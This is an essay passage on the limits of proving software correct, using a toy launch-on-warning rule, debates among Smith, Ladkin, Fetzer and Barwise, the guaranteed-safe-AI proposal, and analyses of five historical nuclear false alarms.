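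Smith thought such lists had no natural end, even for household goods. He imagined ordering a refrigerator and trying to write a contract so precise that any product that met it would be acceptable. The contract would specify the temperature, power consumption, price and volume, but it would probably omit the requirement that the refrigerator not throw objects across the kitchen. It could also be too strict. If it required the temperature to stay between 3 and 6 degrees, a good refrigerator would violate it whenever the owner unplugged it or ran a toaster inside it. A buyer and a supplier can handle such cases through shared common sense, which the programs of 1985 lacked.

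### Does it follow that no reliable system can "ever" be built?

Henry Thompson goes further than Smith in *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, concluding that reliable automatic launch on warning is impossible: "Not now, not in five years, not ever." He was writing about expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. He wrote the article with the group Computing and Social Responsibility, soon after NATO and the Warsaw Pact had installed missiles within eight minutes' flight of their targets.

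Thompson accepts that the hardware might be reliable and that the software might conform perfectly to its specification, but he thinks the system would still fail because the specification would be incomplete. For example, a billing program that correctly subtracts the units paid for from the units used will send a £0.00 bill to a customer who has used nothing. His more serious example is the New York blackout of 1965. He says all the computers controlling the power grid worked exactly as specified, but nobody had anticipated that combination of generator problems.

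The argument for "not ever" needs two premises. One is that a computer can make reliable judgements only if its designers have described in advance every circumstance that might affect those judgements. The other is that such a description is impossible in principle for launch on warning. Thompson later says only that describing them all is "extremely difficult", which would not support "not ever". But suppose it is impossible.

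The problem is then with the premise that a reliable system needs an exhaustive specification. Thompson's billing program had an incomplete specification, but he expects such programs to become serviceable after some trial and error. So a system can be reliable without an exhaustive specification, as long as the circumstances its designers missed are rare or harmless.

Designers may not have to list every possible false alarm if they can find a condition that is met only in an attack. Perimeter came close by waiting for a nuclear explosion, but it was not a launch-on-warning system. Thompson gives good reasons to doubt that any condition sensors can check within minutes would be nearly as safe, because infrared sensor readings are ambiguous and their meaning depends on the context. But he does not prove that no such condition exists.

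His premises support "no guarantee" but not "never". Early in the article he denies that anyone can build an *infallible* system, which follows if every specification is incomplete. By the end he has changed the word and denies that anyone can build a *reliable* one. To support that claim, he would have to show that the overlooked circumstances will come up often enough to matter, which depends on how the world behaves.

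Thompson argues more convincingly in the same article that ordinary software becomes dependable because people use it, see it fail and correct it. Nobody can do this with a launch system, since the first serious failure might leave no one to correct it. Simulations are a poor substitute, because the people who write them draw on the same incomplete specification. Smith uses his diagram to make the same point, that a simulation tests the computer against the model, not the world. This supports a conclusion between "no guarantee" and "never", which is that even if a launch system were reliable, its owners would have little evidence that it was.

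### Ladkin's exceptions

In *Limiting Program Verification* (1996), the computer scientist Peter Ladkin argued that Smith had overstated his case. He agreed that a proof does not guarantee that a program does what its users intend, and said that almost everybody in software engineering accepted this. But he rejected Smith's explanation, which was that every program rests on a model that does "violence" to the world.

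According to Ladkin, Smith fails to distinguish two ways of leaving things out. A scale model of an aircraft in a wind tunnel is a separate object that resembles the real aircraft only in some ways, and it can mislead because it has its own weight and materials. The statement that a jacket is red also leaves things out, such as the jacket's size and pockets, but it is still exactly true. Similarly, if a basket contains five eggs, "five" describes the eggs correctly, and arithmetic about the number holds for the basket. Ladkin concludes that abstraction need not distort anything.

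He also borrows an argument from the philosopher George Berkeley. If people had access to the world only through models, they could never compare a model with the thing it represents, and would have no reason to call it a model of that thing. Since they do make such comparisons, they must have some access to the world itself, so they can sometimes describe the world directly in the specification, without a model.

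For some programs, one can prove everything that matters except the behaviour of the hardware. Ladkin's example is a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two small whole numbers. The requirement is purely mathematical, and people can check that it is the right one. To account for the hardware, he suggests weakening the requirement. If the program satisfies requirement P when the machine works, then the whole system satisfies "P, or the hardware has failed". This doesn't prevent a failure, but if P is violated, the owner knows that the fault is in the hardware and not the program.

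Ladkin treats human operators similarly. A specification can describe how the system will behave if the operators follow their manual, but it can't guarantee that they will. Ladkin had worked on formal descriptions of the Airbus A320, and he mentions that parts of its crew manual exist in formal language. The crew could still depart from it. In the launch example, a rule against mounting training tapes on live machines would simplify the proof, but somebody might still mount one.

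Ladkin's objection refutes the claim that verification can *never* show that a system does what people want, but it has little effect on the case of nuclear launch, as he more or less concedes. He lists the missile early-warning system among those for which nobody may be able to establish precisely whether the system's function matches its users' intentions. The argument from Berkeley doesn't change this. People can sometimes compare a description with the world, but they may not have done so for everything that might look like a missile. The launch program can't make the comparison either, because it receives only *s* and *r*.

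Smith thought that models work best where the relevant objects and relations are regular and clearly defined in advance, as with warehouse stocks or the flight paths of airliners. They work worst where people act on their own intentions. Early warning involves both, since rockets obey the laws of physics but the governments that launch them may be trying to deceive.

### The quarrel over Fetzer

In *Program verification*, the philosopher James Fetzer (1988) distinguished algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which make physical machines do things. Mathematicians can prove things about logical structures, but how a machine will behave is an empirical question. Fetzer concluded that a completely reliable general method of guaranteeing what programs will do was "not even a theoretical possibility".

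Smith questions whether the model fits the world outside the computer, while Fetzer questions whether the mathematics fits the computer itself. Both problems can affect the toy launch rule. The training tape gives false input to a machine that works perfectly, and a damaged memory chip could set *fire* to 1 even if *s* and *r* are both zero.

In *Editorial Process Verification*, a furious letter to the journal that had published Fetzer's article, ten computer scientists accused him of attacking a straw man (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989). They said their field had never promised an absolute guarantee of how a program would run on real hardware. They also pointed to proofs about compilers, operating systems and hardware designs, of which Fetzer seemed unaware. Fetzer answered that he was attacking claims by Tony Hoare and had never called verification useless. He sarcastically offered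 his critics a chance to accompany cruise missiles and verify the programs that the missiles rewrote in flight. He also distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but does not apply to physical systems, from relative verification, which applies to physical systems but is not conclusive.

Fetzer and his critics disagreed less on the central point than they seemed to. If nobody promises certainty about hardware, Fetzer's argument refutes a claim that few people held. Hoare, however, had written that one could in principle use a program's text to work out all the consequences of executing it.

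Later in 1989, the logician Jon Barwise tried to settle the dispute in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*. He thought that many people in it confused a mathematical model with the thing it describes, which he called the Fallacy of Identification. A proof about a program is mathematically certain, but its practical usefulness depends on how accurately the model describes the computer. The same is true of all applied mathematics. For example, engineers can predict very well where a satellite will be next week, though nobody can prove it with mathematical certainty. Barwise thought mathematical models of computers were better than most, because people design computers and understand how they work.

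Barwise was less confident about a computer's surroundings. He distinguished program correctness, which means that the program carries out the intended algorithm, from the correctness of the whole computer system, which also requires that the algorithm be right for the job. Showing this requires an accurate model of the environment and the users, and Barwise wrote that modelling the solar system was "a piece of cake" by comparison. He cited Smith on the point, and named air traffic control and the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence project of the time, as systems where unexpected situations were a constant danger.

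This ranking of the two problems seems right for nuclear launch. Chips fail in ways engineers can measure, and a second computer can often catch the error. But a second computer running the same rule on the same tape would also launch.

Barwise also discussed an objection from 1979, that the proofs themselves might be wrong. Mathematicians read each other's proofs and find mistakes, but hardly anyone wants to read a long and boring proof about a program. Barwise thought that better programming languages and automatic proof checkers could help. They do reduce the risk of a faulty proof, but an automatic checker tests only whether each step follows the rules of logic, not whether assumption B is true.

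Thirty years later, Ladkin (2019) returned to the controversy in a mailing-list post, *Fetzer*, and offered a short refutation of the claim that verification is impossible. Verification compares a program with a specification. If the specification is logically true, it requires nothing of the program, so every program satisfies it and the proof takes one step. Ladkin added that a dependable system also needs a correct specification. His example is a good answer to the claim, but it should not reassure anyone who has to rely on a proof, because a program can be "proved correct" when the proof establishes nothing of interest about it.

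### What the attempt to prove brings out

Defenders of verification can reply that searching for a proof often reveals mistakes, including mistakes in the specification. Smith agreed, saying that proofs force people to state their model explicitly and completely, and that many simple errors come from vagueness about the model.

The toy launch rule contains such an error because it allows N to be set to zero. Both sensors would then always report at least N tracks, and the system would fire even when they detected nothing. The proof would remain valid, because the postcondition also holds for N = 0. A designer could find the error by trying to prove that the system never fires when the satellites report nothing. She would assume that *s* is 0 and *fire* is 1, and derive 0 ≥ N, which is a contradiction only if N is at least 1. To complete the proof, she would have to add "N ≥ 1" to the precondition,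 which would fix the error.

An attempt to prove W is useful in the same way. It fails until someone writes down assumption B, and a reviewer can then ask what else might produce N tracks on both sensors. The mathematics can't answer that question. It can show that N must be at least 1 because N is a symbol in the program, but the program has no symbols for training tapes or the moon, so somebody has to think of them. Smith saw no reason to believe that a proof would have revealed the moon as a possible cause before the false alarm of 1960.

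Another reply is that people also reason from partial models, so Smith's argument should count as much against a president as against a computer. Smith also granted this, saying that people should be uneasy about any plan that has a machine or a person decide within seconds to annihilate Europe. In both cases there isn't enough time to discover that the model is wrong. His argument therefore doesn't support human decisions as such. Smith concluded instead that governments should use treaty negotiations to slow their weapons systems down.

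### Can the proof include the world?

One way to make a proof cover a system's effects on the world is to include a description of the world in the proof. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose this for advanced AI systems in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, partly because they think testing alone can't provide enough assurance. Their "guaranteed safe" systems need a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier produces a proof that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model, or at least an upper limit on the probability that it won't.

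The proof about the toy launch rule only relates inputs to outputs. Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs that relate inputs to *outcomes*, as statement W does. They know that the world model may be wrong, and have several ways of dealing with this. The most important is to have the model allow for more possibilities than can really occur wherever the designers do not know what will happen, and to require the proof to hold for all of them. They suggest this particularly for human behaviour, where the model would list everything a person might do rather than predict what the person will do, and the verifier would check the system against each possibility.

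This improves on the kind of proof that Smith criticised. A cautious model of the toy system would allow an operator to mount any tape on any machine. The verifier would then fail to prove W, because the model allows a tape with 200 tracks for each sensor to be mounted when there is no attack. The designers would learn about the problem before anyone switched the system on.

The designers could separate the two data feeds so that one tape cannot supply both numbers, but a cautious model would also include two simultaneous errors, or an enemy who feeds false data into both channels. If the model contains any situation in which there is no attack but the sensors report what they would report in one, W is false for every program that would fire on that evidence in a real attack, because the program receives the same numbers in both situations and has to do the same thing. To prove that such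 a program is safe, the designers would have to remove those situations from the model, which means assuming that they never occur.

Probabilities soften this dilemma. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε in each step, and a proof shows that the system is safe for *n* steps according to the model, then the system will actually be safe for those steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each step is a day and ε is one in ten thousand, the system is safe for a year with a probability of at least 0.9999³⁶⁵, or about 96%. If ε is one in a million, the figure is about 99.96%. The proof is the same in both cases. Only ε differs, and somebody has to estimate it from experience with the world.

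Dalrymple and colleagues also answer the objection that the world is too complex for an accurate model. They argue that every safety method relies on some beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. That is true, and Smith would probably have welcomed it. They add that if nobody can make a sufficiently accurate model, presumably nobody can ensure that the system is safe by any other method. Smith made nearly the same point about automatic launch on warning.

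Another of their answers does not apply to nuclear launch. They argue that an AI system can seriously endanger humanity only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which would mean that accurate models of the world are possible. The toy launch rule has no plans and understands nothing, but it is dangerous because someone has connected it to missiles.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. Models that have been proved to be faithful simplifications of the laws of physics rank near the top. But they point out that even perfect physics would not be enough, because safety also depends on the present state of the world, which people have to observe. A launch system can use physics to calculate how a missile flies and how the moon reflects radar, but it needs observations to determine whether a country is under attack.

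### Why undecidability is a different limit

A 1936 result from the theory of computation doesn't settle the question, though people sometimes cite it as if it did. Alan Turing showed that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a procedure existed, one could write a program that applies it to its own code, then runs forever if the prediction is that it stops, and stops if the prediction is that it runs forever. The prediction would be wrong either way, so the procedure can't exist. Computer scientists call a question undecidable if no procedure answers it correctly in every case.

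Symons and Horner (2019) explain in *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification* that no general method can determine, for every program and every specification, whether the program satisfies the specification. One possible specification is "the program eventually stops", and no method can determine for every program whether it does. People can still verify particular programs, and often do. Symons and Horner list successes, including the verification of a control system that protects buildings against earthquakes, which found errors in the system's design. The toy launch rule has no loops, so it obviously stops, and its proof took one paragraph. Engineers can also choose to write programs that are easy to verify. If they can't find a proof for a launch program, they can simplify the program or refuse to use it.

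Smith's argument also doesn't depend on undecidability, which limits what people can find out about the relation between programs and specifications. His argument concerns the other side of his diagram. If an oracle could instantly answer every question about whether a program meets its specification, it would confirm that the toy launch rule does, and the system would still fire on the training tape.

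Symons and Horner also offer a new proof, independent of Turing's result, that general verification is impossible. It uses a theorem of logic which implies that infinitely many mathematical structures satisfy the usual basic axioms of arithmetic. They argue that someone verifying a program that does arithmetic would have to check each structure separately and would never finish. They discuss the objection that most of these structures contain extra numbers that nobody has in mind when talking about arithmetic. A more basic difficulty is that a single proof can cover infinitely many cases at once, as the proof of the launch rule did for all whole numbers, so it isn't clear why each structure should need its own check.

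A recent preprint, *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026), claims a similar limit for AI safety. It considers records of what an AI system received, what it did and which policy it had to follow. The Kolmogorov complexity of a record is the length of the shortest program that can produce it, so a record with no pattern has high complexity. Hasan proves that, for any fixed and sound proof system, there is a level of complexity such that the system can never prove that a particular record both complies with the policy and has a complexity above that level. He concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant records of high complexity.

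Hasan's conclusion goes further than his theorem. Suppose the policy is "do not fire", and a record consists of a long, patternless stream of sensor data followed by *fire* = 0. A verifier may be unable to prove that the stream is complex, but it can certify compliance by checking the last digit, and it can do this for every compliant record, however complex. Hasan also says that his result concerns universal verifiers and does not stop anyone from certifying a single instance, and he recommends that systems attach a proof to each decision. A launch system could do that, but if it fired on the training tape, the attached proof would correctly show that *s* and *r* were both at least N, even though there was no attack.

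## Would a proof have prevented the false alarms on record?

A proof of correctness could have prevented one of the five best-known false alarms. That alarm began when a chip failed at NORAD in June 1980, and the proof would have had to allow for failing chips. In the other four cases, nobody has shown that a program violated its specification.

The American alarms are the best documented because Congress and its auditors investigated NORAD in 1980 and 1981, and the government has since declassified many of the papers. Public accounts of the Soviet alarm of 1983 and the Russian one of 1995 come mostly from people involved, so the details are less certain.

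### The moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960, a radar station at Thule in Greenland reported Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The station, the first in the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), was picking up echoes from the rising moon. According to Smith, the officers who conferred about the report doubted it because the station was new, international tension was not particularly high and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

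*History of BMEWS, 1957-1964*, a declassified Air Force study by Ray, dates the station's initial operational capability to 1 October, four days before the alarm. The Air Force did not declare the station ready even for manual operation until 31 December.

In 1957 the Air Force required BMEWS to reject false alarms caused by meteors and atmospheric phenomena, according to Ray's summary of the requirement, which does not mention the moon. The planners also wanted large tracking radars that could follow individual objects, partly to reduce false alarms. But the Defense Department had capped the budget, and Thule opened with only search radars. Its first tracking radar was not finished until July 1961.

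The search radars had a range of about 2,500 nautical miles, and the moon is some 80 times farther away. It could still look like a nearby object because a radar calculates distance from the time its pulse takes to return. An echo from 2,500 nautical miles comes back after about 31 thousandths of a second, while one from the moon takes about 2.6 seconds. By then, a radar that transmits every few hundredths of a second has sent dozens more pulses. The computer at Thule probably matched the moon's echo to the latest of these pulses and so calculated a distance within the radar's normal range.

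Borning thought that a proof would not have helped, since nobody had considered the moon when writing the specification. That is true if the specification only described how to calculate a distance from two times, because the program would have met it even when the echoes came from the moon. If the specification had instead required the calculated distance to be the object's true distance, the proof would have needed to assume that every echo comes from the latest pulse, and so that nothing beyond the radar's range returns a detectable echo. Somebody reviewing that assumption might well have thought of the moon. So a proof could have helped, but only if the engineers had chosen to specify something about the world outside the computer.

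Two popular details of this story are doubtful. The first is the claim, made by Borning and repeated in Wright's *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015), that the system reported an attack "with a certainty of 99.9 percent". The brief account in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which cites a declassified study, mentions the moon echoes but no percentage. Ray does report that planners expected BMEWS to have a 99% chance of detecting a missile raid once it had both kinds of radar, but the chance of an attack if there is an alarm can be far lower than the chance of an alarm if there is an attack. Even if a computer did print "99.9 percent", it could only have compared the explanations its designers had given it, which did not include the moon.

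The second is Smith's statement that someone tried to override the alarm but failed because an iceberg had cut an undersea telephone cable. Ray's history is consistent with this but doesn't confirm it. One main route from Thule to NORAD ran through a submarine cable to Newfoundland, and the other, by radio, became fully operational only in September 1961. A break in the cable in October 1960 could therefore have cut the station's only main link. However, Ray gives two dates for the cable route, September and December 1960, so it may not have been carrying warning data at the time of the alarm.

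Accounts also differ on how many missiles the station reported. Smith describes a large contingent, Borning a massive attack, and Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* dozens of missiles. None of them reliably states when the mistake was discovered, though the National Security Archive says it was discovered quickly.

### Simulated missiles on live screens

On 9 November 1979, the screens at NORAD showed a simulated mass missile attack as if it were real, and the system automatically sent the warning to other command posts. Ten fighters took off, and so did the plane from which the president would direct a nuclear war, without the president on board.

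How the simulated attack data reached the live system remains unclear. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. Borning describes a test tape fed into a computer that was connected to the warning system by mistake. Smith blames an operator who mounted a training tape. The National Security Archive calls the wrong-tape version a distortion. It says NORAD was testing its new computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data "was inexplicably transferred into the regular warning display". NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the failure exactly. In March 1980, General James Hartinger was still unsure whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

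A State Department cable of the time mentions the mistaken transmission of part of a tape, so there may well have been one. The claim that a careless operator put it on the wrong machine is unsupported. Whether a proof would have helped depends on the cause. If a program let test data through in breach of its specification, that was an ordinary bug, which verification is good at finding. But if an operator connected two machines that should have been separate, the programs may all have done what they were supposed to do.

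The most useful proof would have shown that nothing written by a test program can reach a live display. If software alone keeps the two apart, this is a property of the software that engineers can try to prove, but a cable between the machines would make the proof irrelevant. Proving anything about the whole system was not feasible. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, counts 84 computers and over 10 million software instructions, at a time when researchers could verify programs of a few hundred lines.

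NORAD officers had asked for a separate computer for testing before the alarm, but were refused for lack of funds. Afterward they got a $16 million test facility away from Cheyenne Mountain. This was simpler than a proof, and better because it worked whichever explanation of the accident was right.

The sensors exposed the error. A few days later, Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Jimmy Carter in a report, which the White House aide Odom passed on in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). According to Brown, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed within sixty seconds that something was wrong, because NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way while the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. Brown wrote that the officers conclusively judged the threat false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical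 Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, including three minutes of test data. The two figures may refer to different moments in the same conference, but Brown was also trying to reassure the president.

In the most famous part of the story, told by Robert Gates, a later defense secretary, Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, with a call at three in the morning to report 250 missiles and then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when Odom called back to say that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates and the National Security Archive date the call to November 1979. But the alarm of 3 June 1980 began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington, and a headline in a later National Security Archive posting quotes Odom as having monitored that night's conference call. The June fault also turned zeros into twos, which could explain a figure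 like 2,200, though not 250. Gates heard the story from Brzezinski, and one of them may have confused the two alarms.

### Twos in place of zeros

Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) give the fullest account of the June alarms in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. On 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, where nobody had seen any missiles. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. SAC's display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Later, the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched ones.

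All these reports came through NORAD's communications equipment, while the sensors had detected nothing. The numbers followed no sensible pattern and differed from one command post to another. Hart and Goldwater say that every command post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. Borning says the alert lasted three minutes and twelve seconds, but that figure isn't in Hart and Goldwater's report, which he names as his main source.

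The fault was in a multiplexer, a machine that put the results of NORAD's analysis into messages for the other command posts. It constantly sent messages to test the lines, in the same format as a real attack warning but with zeros in place of the missile counts. When a chip failed, some of the zeros became twos. According to Hart and Goldwater, the digit was always 2, and its position and the command post that received it varied at random, though Smith and Borning both describe the digits themselves as random.

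NORAD left the equipment as it was, hoping the error would happen again, and it did on 6 June. More bomber crews started their engines. GAO lists this among the occasions when senior officers held a Threat Assessment Conference, the second of the three levels of alarm. But the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo written the same day, says the response stayed below that level. The National Security Archive has since found papers on a minor false alert on 28 May, previously unknown to the public.

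There is good evidence that the 46-cent chip was the cause, but it is not quite certain. Hart and Goldwater's appendix names the chip as the cause and reports that laboratories ruled out tarnish on its pins. But in July Brown told Carter that NORAD had been "unable to get the suspected circuit to fail again under tests".

Inadequate error checking was to blame as well as the broken chip. Borning calls it a "grave oversight" that NORAD sent such important data without standard error detection, and GAO blames "insufficient software checks on outgoing missile warning messages". There is no evidence that a program violated its specification, and apparently nobody had specified what should happen if the equipment changed a number in an outgoing message.

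### The proof that would have worked

Of the false alarms on record, this one is the strongest case for verification. A proof that assumed working hardware would have missed the fault, but engineers can also write a *fault model*, which states what may go wrong, and try to prove that the system stays safe when it does.

The requirement might be that SAC never accepts a number of missiles different from the one NORAD calculated. An attempt to prove this would have failed immediately with the messages used in 1980. If SAC received 002, either NORAD had detected two missiles, or it had detected none and a chip had failed. The message was the same in both cases, so no program at SAC could have told them apart.

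The remedy is to send some extra information. In the usual binary codes for digits, 0 and 2 differ in a single bit. In the simplest of these codes 0 is 0000 and 2 is 0010, so a fault that switches the third bit on will turn one into the other. Suppose that the sender adds a fifth bit to each digit, called a parity bit, and chooses it so that the number of ones is always even:

```
digit 0:   0000 0     (no ones)
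digit 2:   0010 1     (two ones)
0 after the fault:   0010 0     (one one: reject)
```

The receiver rejects a message if any digit in it has an odd number of ones. In the fault model, the faulty equipment may switch on the third bit of any or all of the digits that pass through it, but it does not change the other bits.

The proof takes each digit separately. If the digit's third bit was already 1, the fault changes nothing and the receiver gets the right digit. If the third bit was 0, the fault changes exactly one bit, so the number of ones goes from even to odd and the receiver rejects the message. SAC therefore either gets the right number or knows that something is wrong.

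Whether a parity check catches the error depends on the details of the fault model. A single parity bit for a whole three-digit number would catch 200 but not 220, because two changed bits leave the number of ones even. The sender also has to calculate the parity bits before the digits reach the faulty part, because a parity bit calculated after a 0 has turned into a 2 will match the wrong digit.

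NORAD's repairs followed the same reasoning. It added parity bits and a cyclic redundancy check, a longer check value calculated from the whole message, along with programs that compared what went out with what had gone in. It also changed the test messages so that they no longer looked like attack warnings, and installed a display that let its staff see, for the first time, what they were sending. These measures would also work against other faulty parts, which mattered because there were doubts about the chip.

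To write a proof, the engineers would have had to ask what happens when a component fails. But error-detecting codes were standard practice by 1980, and a careful review of the design should have raised the same question. Verification can catch a fault of this kind, but NORAD could have avoided it without verification.

### Sunlight and a research rocket

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite reported that the United States had launched a missile. The system then reported four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre south of Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that he had expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, that he did not trust the new satellite system, and that the ground radars had found nothing. By his own account he decided within about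 five minutes, before the radars could confirm that the alarm was false, because real missiles would not yet have come over the horizon.

The usual explanation is that sunlight happened to reflect off high clouds into the satellite's sensors that night, and the sensors registered it as rocket exhaust. The satellites viewed the American missile fields from a shallow angle so that a rising missile would stand out against the blackness of space.

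If this is right, the software worked as intended. It had to report bright spots that looked like rocket engines, and the reflections looked like rocket engines. A proof would have confirmed that it reported them correctly. To prove that it reported *only* missiles, the designers would have needed to assume that nothing else over the missile fields could look like a missile to the satellite's sensors, and the alarm showed that this was false. As at Thule, they might have questioned the assumption if they had seen it in writing. But it is much harder to list every way clouds can reflect sunlight than to predict when the moon will rise.

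On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large rocket from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had told the Russian government in advance, but the message did not reach the crews of the warning radars. The crews detected a rocket on a path that an American missile launched from a submarine in the Norwegian Sea could have taken. One such missile, exploding high over Russia, might have blinded the radars before a larger attack. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. After several minutes, the officers could see that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Specialists still disagree about how serious the incident was.

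In this case neither the equipment nor the software seems to have failed. The radar detected a real rocket and tracked it properly. The mistake was a failure to deliver a message between government offices, which no proof about a warning program would have prevented.

| Incident | What failed | Did a program break its specification? | Could a proof have removed the fault? | What exposed the error, and when |
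|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon echo, October 1960 | The designers' idea of what a radar might detect | No sign of it | Perhaps, if the specification had concerned true distances | The officers' doubts; no reliable time |
| Simulated attack, November 1979 | The separation of test data from live data | Unknown | Perhaps, if only software kept them apart | Sensors had detected nothing; doubts within 1 minute, conclusion after 6 or 8 |
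| Failed chip, June 1980 | A chip, and messages without an error check | No sign of it | Yes, with a suitable fault model | Sensors had detected nothing and displays disagreed; about 3 minutes |
| Sunlit clouds, September 1983 | The satellites' ability to tell rockets from reflections | No sign of it | Probably not | Petrov's doubts after about 5 minutes; radars later |
| Research rocket, January 1995 | The delivery of Norway's notice | No sign of it | No | The rocket's path, after several minutes |

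### What an automatic two-sensor rule would have done

The five alarms can also be used to test automation. Suppose the toy launch rule had controlled the missiles, launching them whenever satellites and radars each reported at least N attacking missiles. Whether it would have launched them depends largely on where the missile counts came from.

In 1960 there were no infrared warning satellites, so the rule could not have operated. If there had been, they would have detected no rocket exhaust when the moon rose, so the rule would not have been triggered.

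A rule that read the sensors directly would not have fired in 1979 either, because, according to Brown, neither the satellites nor the radars had detected anything. But a rule that took its numbers from NORAD's processed picture of the attack might have fired, for the same reason that the toy rule fired on the training tape.

The failed chip came after NORAD's analysis, so a rule installed at NORAD would have used the numbers before they reached the chip and would not have fired. A rule at SAC that relied on NORAD's messages could have fired if it accepted the corrupted numbers as already confirmed. SAC's own procedure had a similar weakness. Until June 1980, its duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers and tankers on any indication of an attack. Afterwards, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's data with data received directly from the sensors.

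Giving the rule direct data everywhere would not have been easy. Hart and Goldwater explain that the satellites and the main radar for submarine-launched missiles sent their data straight to all four major command posts. Every other sensor, including the BMEWS radars that would confirm an attack by land-based missiles, reported only to NORAD. In such an attack, a computer at SAC would have received satellite data directly but depended on NORAD's computers for the radar data.

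In 1983, the rule would not have triggered a launch, because it required radar confirmation. Without that requirement, it would have triggered one for any N up to five.

The Norwegian rocket is the hardest case for the rule. The rule probably would not have fired in 1995, but only by luck, because Russia's satellites covered the missile fields in the United States and not the sea off Norway. The rocket was real, with a hot exhaust that an infrared satellite could detect and a body that a radar could track. If Russia had had satellites with a wider view, both kinds of sensor could have correctly reported a rocket, and with N set to 1, the rule could have fired.

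Something similar had already happened to the United States in March 1980, when the Soviet Union fired four submarine-launched missiles from near the Kuril Islands as part of troop training. Early data on one of them suggested that it might land in the United States, and senior officers held a Threat Assessment Conference about it. Using two kinds of sensor protects well against errors in either one, but not when the system is wrong about the purpose or destination of a real missile.

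| Incident | Rule that reads the sensors directly | Rule that reads processed data |
|---|---|---|
| Moon echo, 1960 | No | No, without satellite data |
| Simulated attack, 1979 | No | Probably yes |
| Failed chip, 1980 | No | Yes at SAC, if it trusted NORAD's messages |
| Sunlit clouds, 1983 | No | No |
| Research rocket, 1995 | No, but possible with wider satellite coverage and N = 1 | The same |

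A higher N would have prevented a launch in 1995 regardless of the satellite data. It would also have let an enemy fire a few missiles, for example to blind the radars, without triggering the rule, which is what the Russian officers were worried about.

If the rule had read the sensors directly, it would not have triggered a launch in any of the five false alarms. That is a good argument for using two kinds of sensor and short, separate data paths. It is weaker evidence for handing the launch decision to software, because anyone designing a rule today already knows about these alarms and can choose one that would have handled them correctly.

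Supposedly separate communication lines can also share a point of failure. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation describes an occasion when SAC lost contact with BMEWS and NORAD and alerted all its bases in the United States. The telephone and telegraph lines between NORAD and SAC were supposed to be independent, but they all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. The bomber crews started their engines and waited until a B-52 near Thule reached the radar station by radio and reported that there had been no attack.

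### Alarms that people caught

People caught all five of these false alarms. If one had led to a launch, there would probably be no official inquiry into it, so these cases don't show how often such alarms end well. They also don't show that a machine would have launched in the same circumstances, since engineers who knew that nobody would check the system's output might have built in more safeguards.

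The list is also incomplete. Borning wrote in 1987 that he had been unable to find out whether the Soviet warning system had ever failed, although Petrov's alarm had occurred more than three years earlier. The Pentagon admitted that it would not have announced the American failures if the press had not heard of them.

Investigators judged the danger of the known alarms differently. Hart and Goldwater wrote that "in no way" had the June incidents brought the United States close to nuclear war, and Borning agreed that the country had been nowhere near launching its missiles. GAO thought that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis", and it testified four years later that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". These statements are compatible, because starting a bomber's engines is still far from launching a missile. Bombers, unlike missiles,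 could take off on a warning and be called back, as Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues (1975) point out in *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*. But the other side may notice the preparations and respond with its own. When reporters asked the Pentagon in 1980 whether a false alert could set off such a chain reaction, officials would not rule it out.

Most of these alarms also came at fairly quiet times. The exception was Petrov's in 1983, which came only weeks after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner. None came during a war between the nuclear powers or a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962. Borning expected officers to be much less willing to blame the computer during a war or crisis like that, because other reports might seem to support the warning.

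He gives an example from November 1956, when the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising coincided. In one night, the American military headquarters in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there, and a Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles. One American general reportedly feared the reports might trigger NATO's war plan. The jets were a flock of swans, the fighters were escorting the Syrian president, the bomber had broken down, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise. The four reports did not come from the same faulty machine, and anyone who treated them as independent confirmations would have had more than the two that a two-sensor rule requires.

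## How rare would false launches have to be, and could anyone show it?

Under one set of illustrative assumptions, an alarm would be 99% likely to be real only if false alarms came less than once in about 270,000 years. Nobody could establish such a rate by testing. A proof that the software is correct can remove one cause of false launches, but the other causes remain.

### What one alarm is worth

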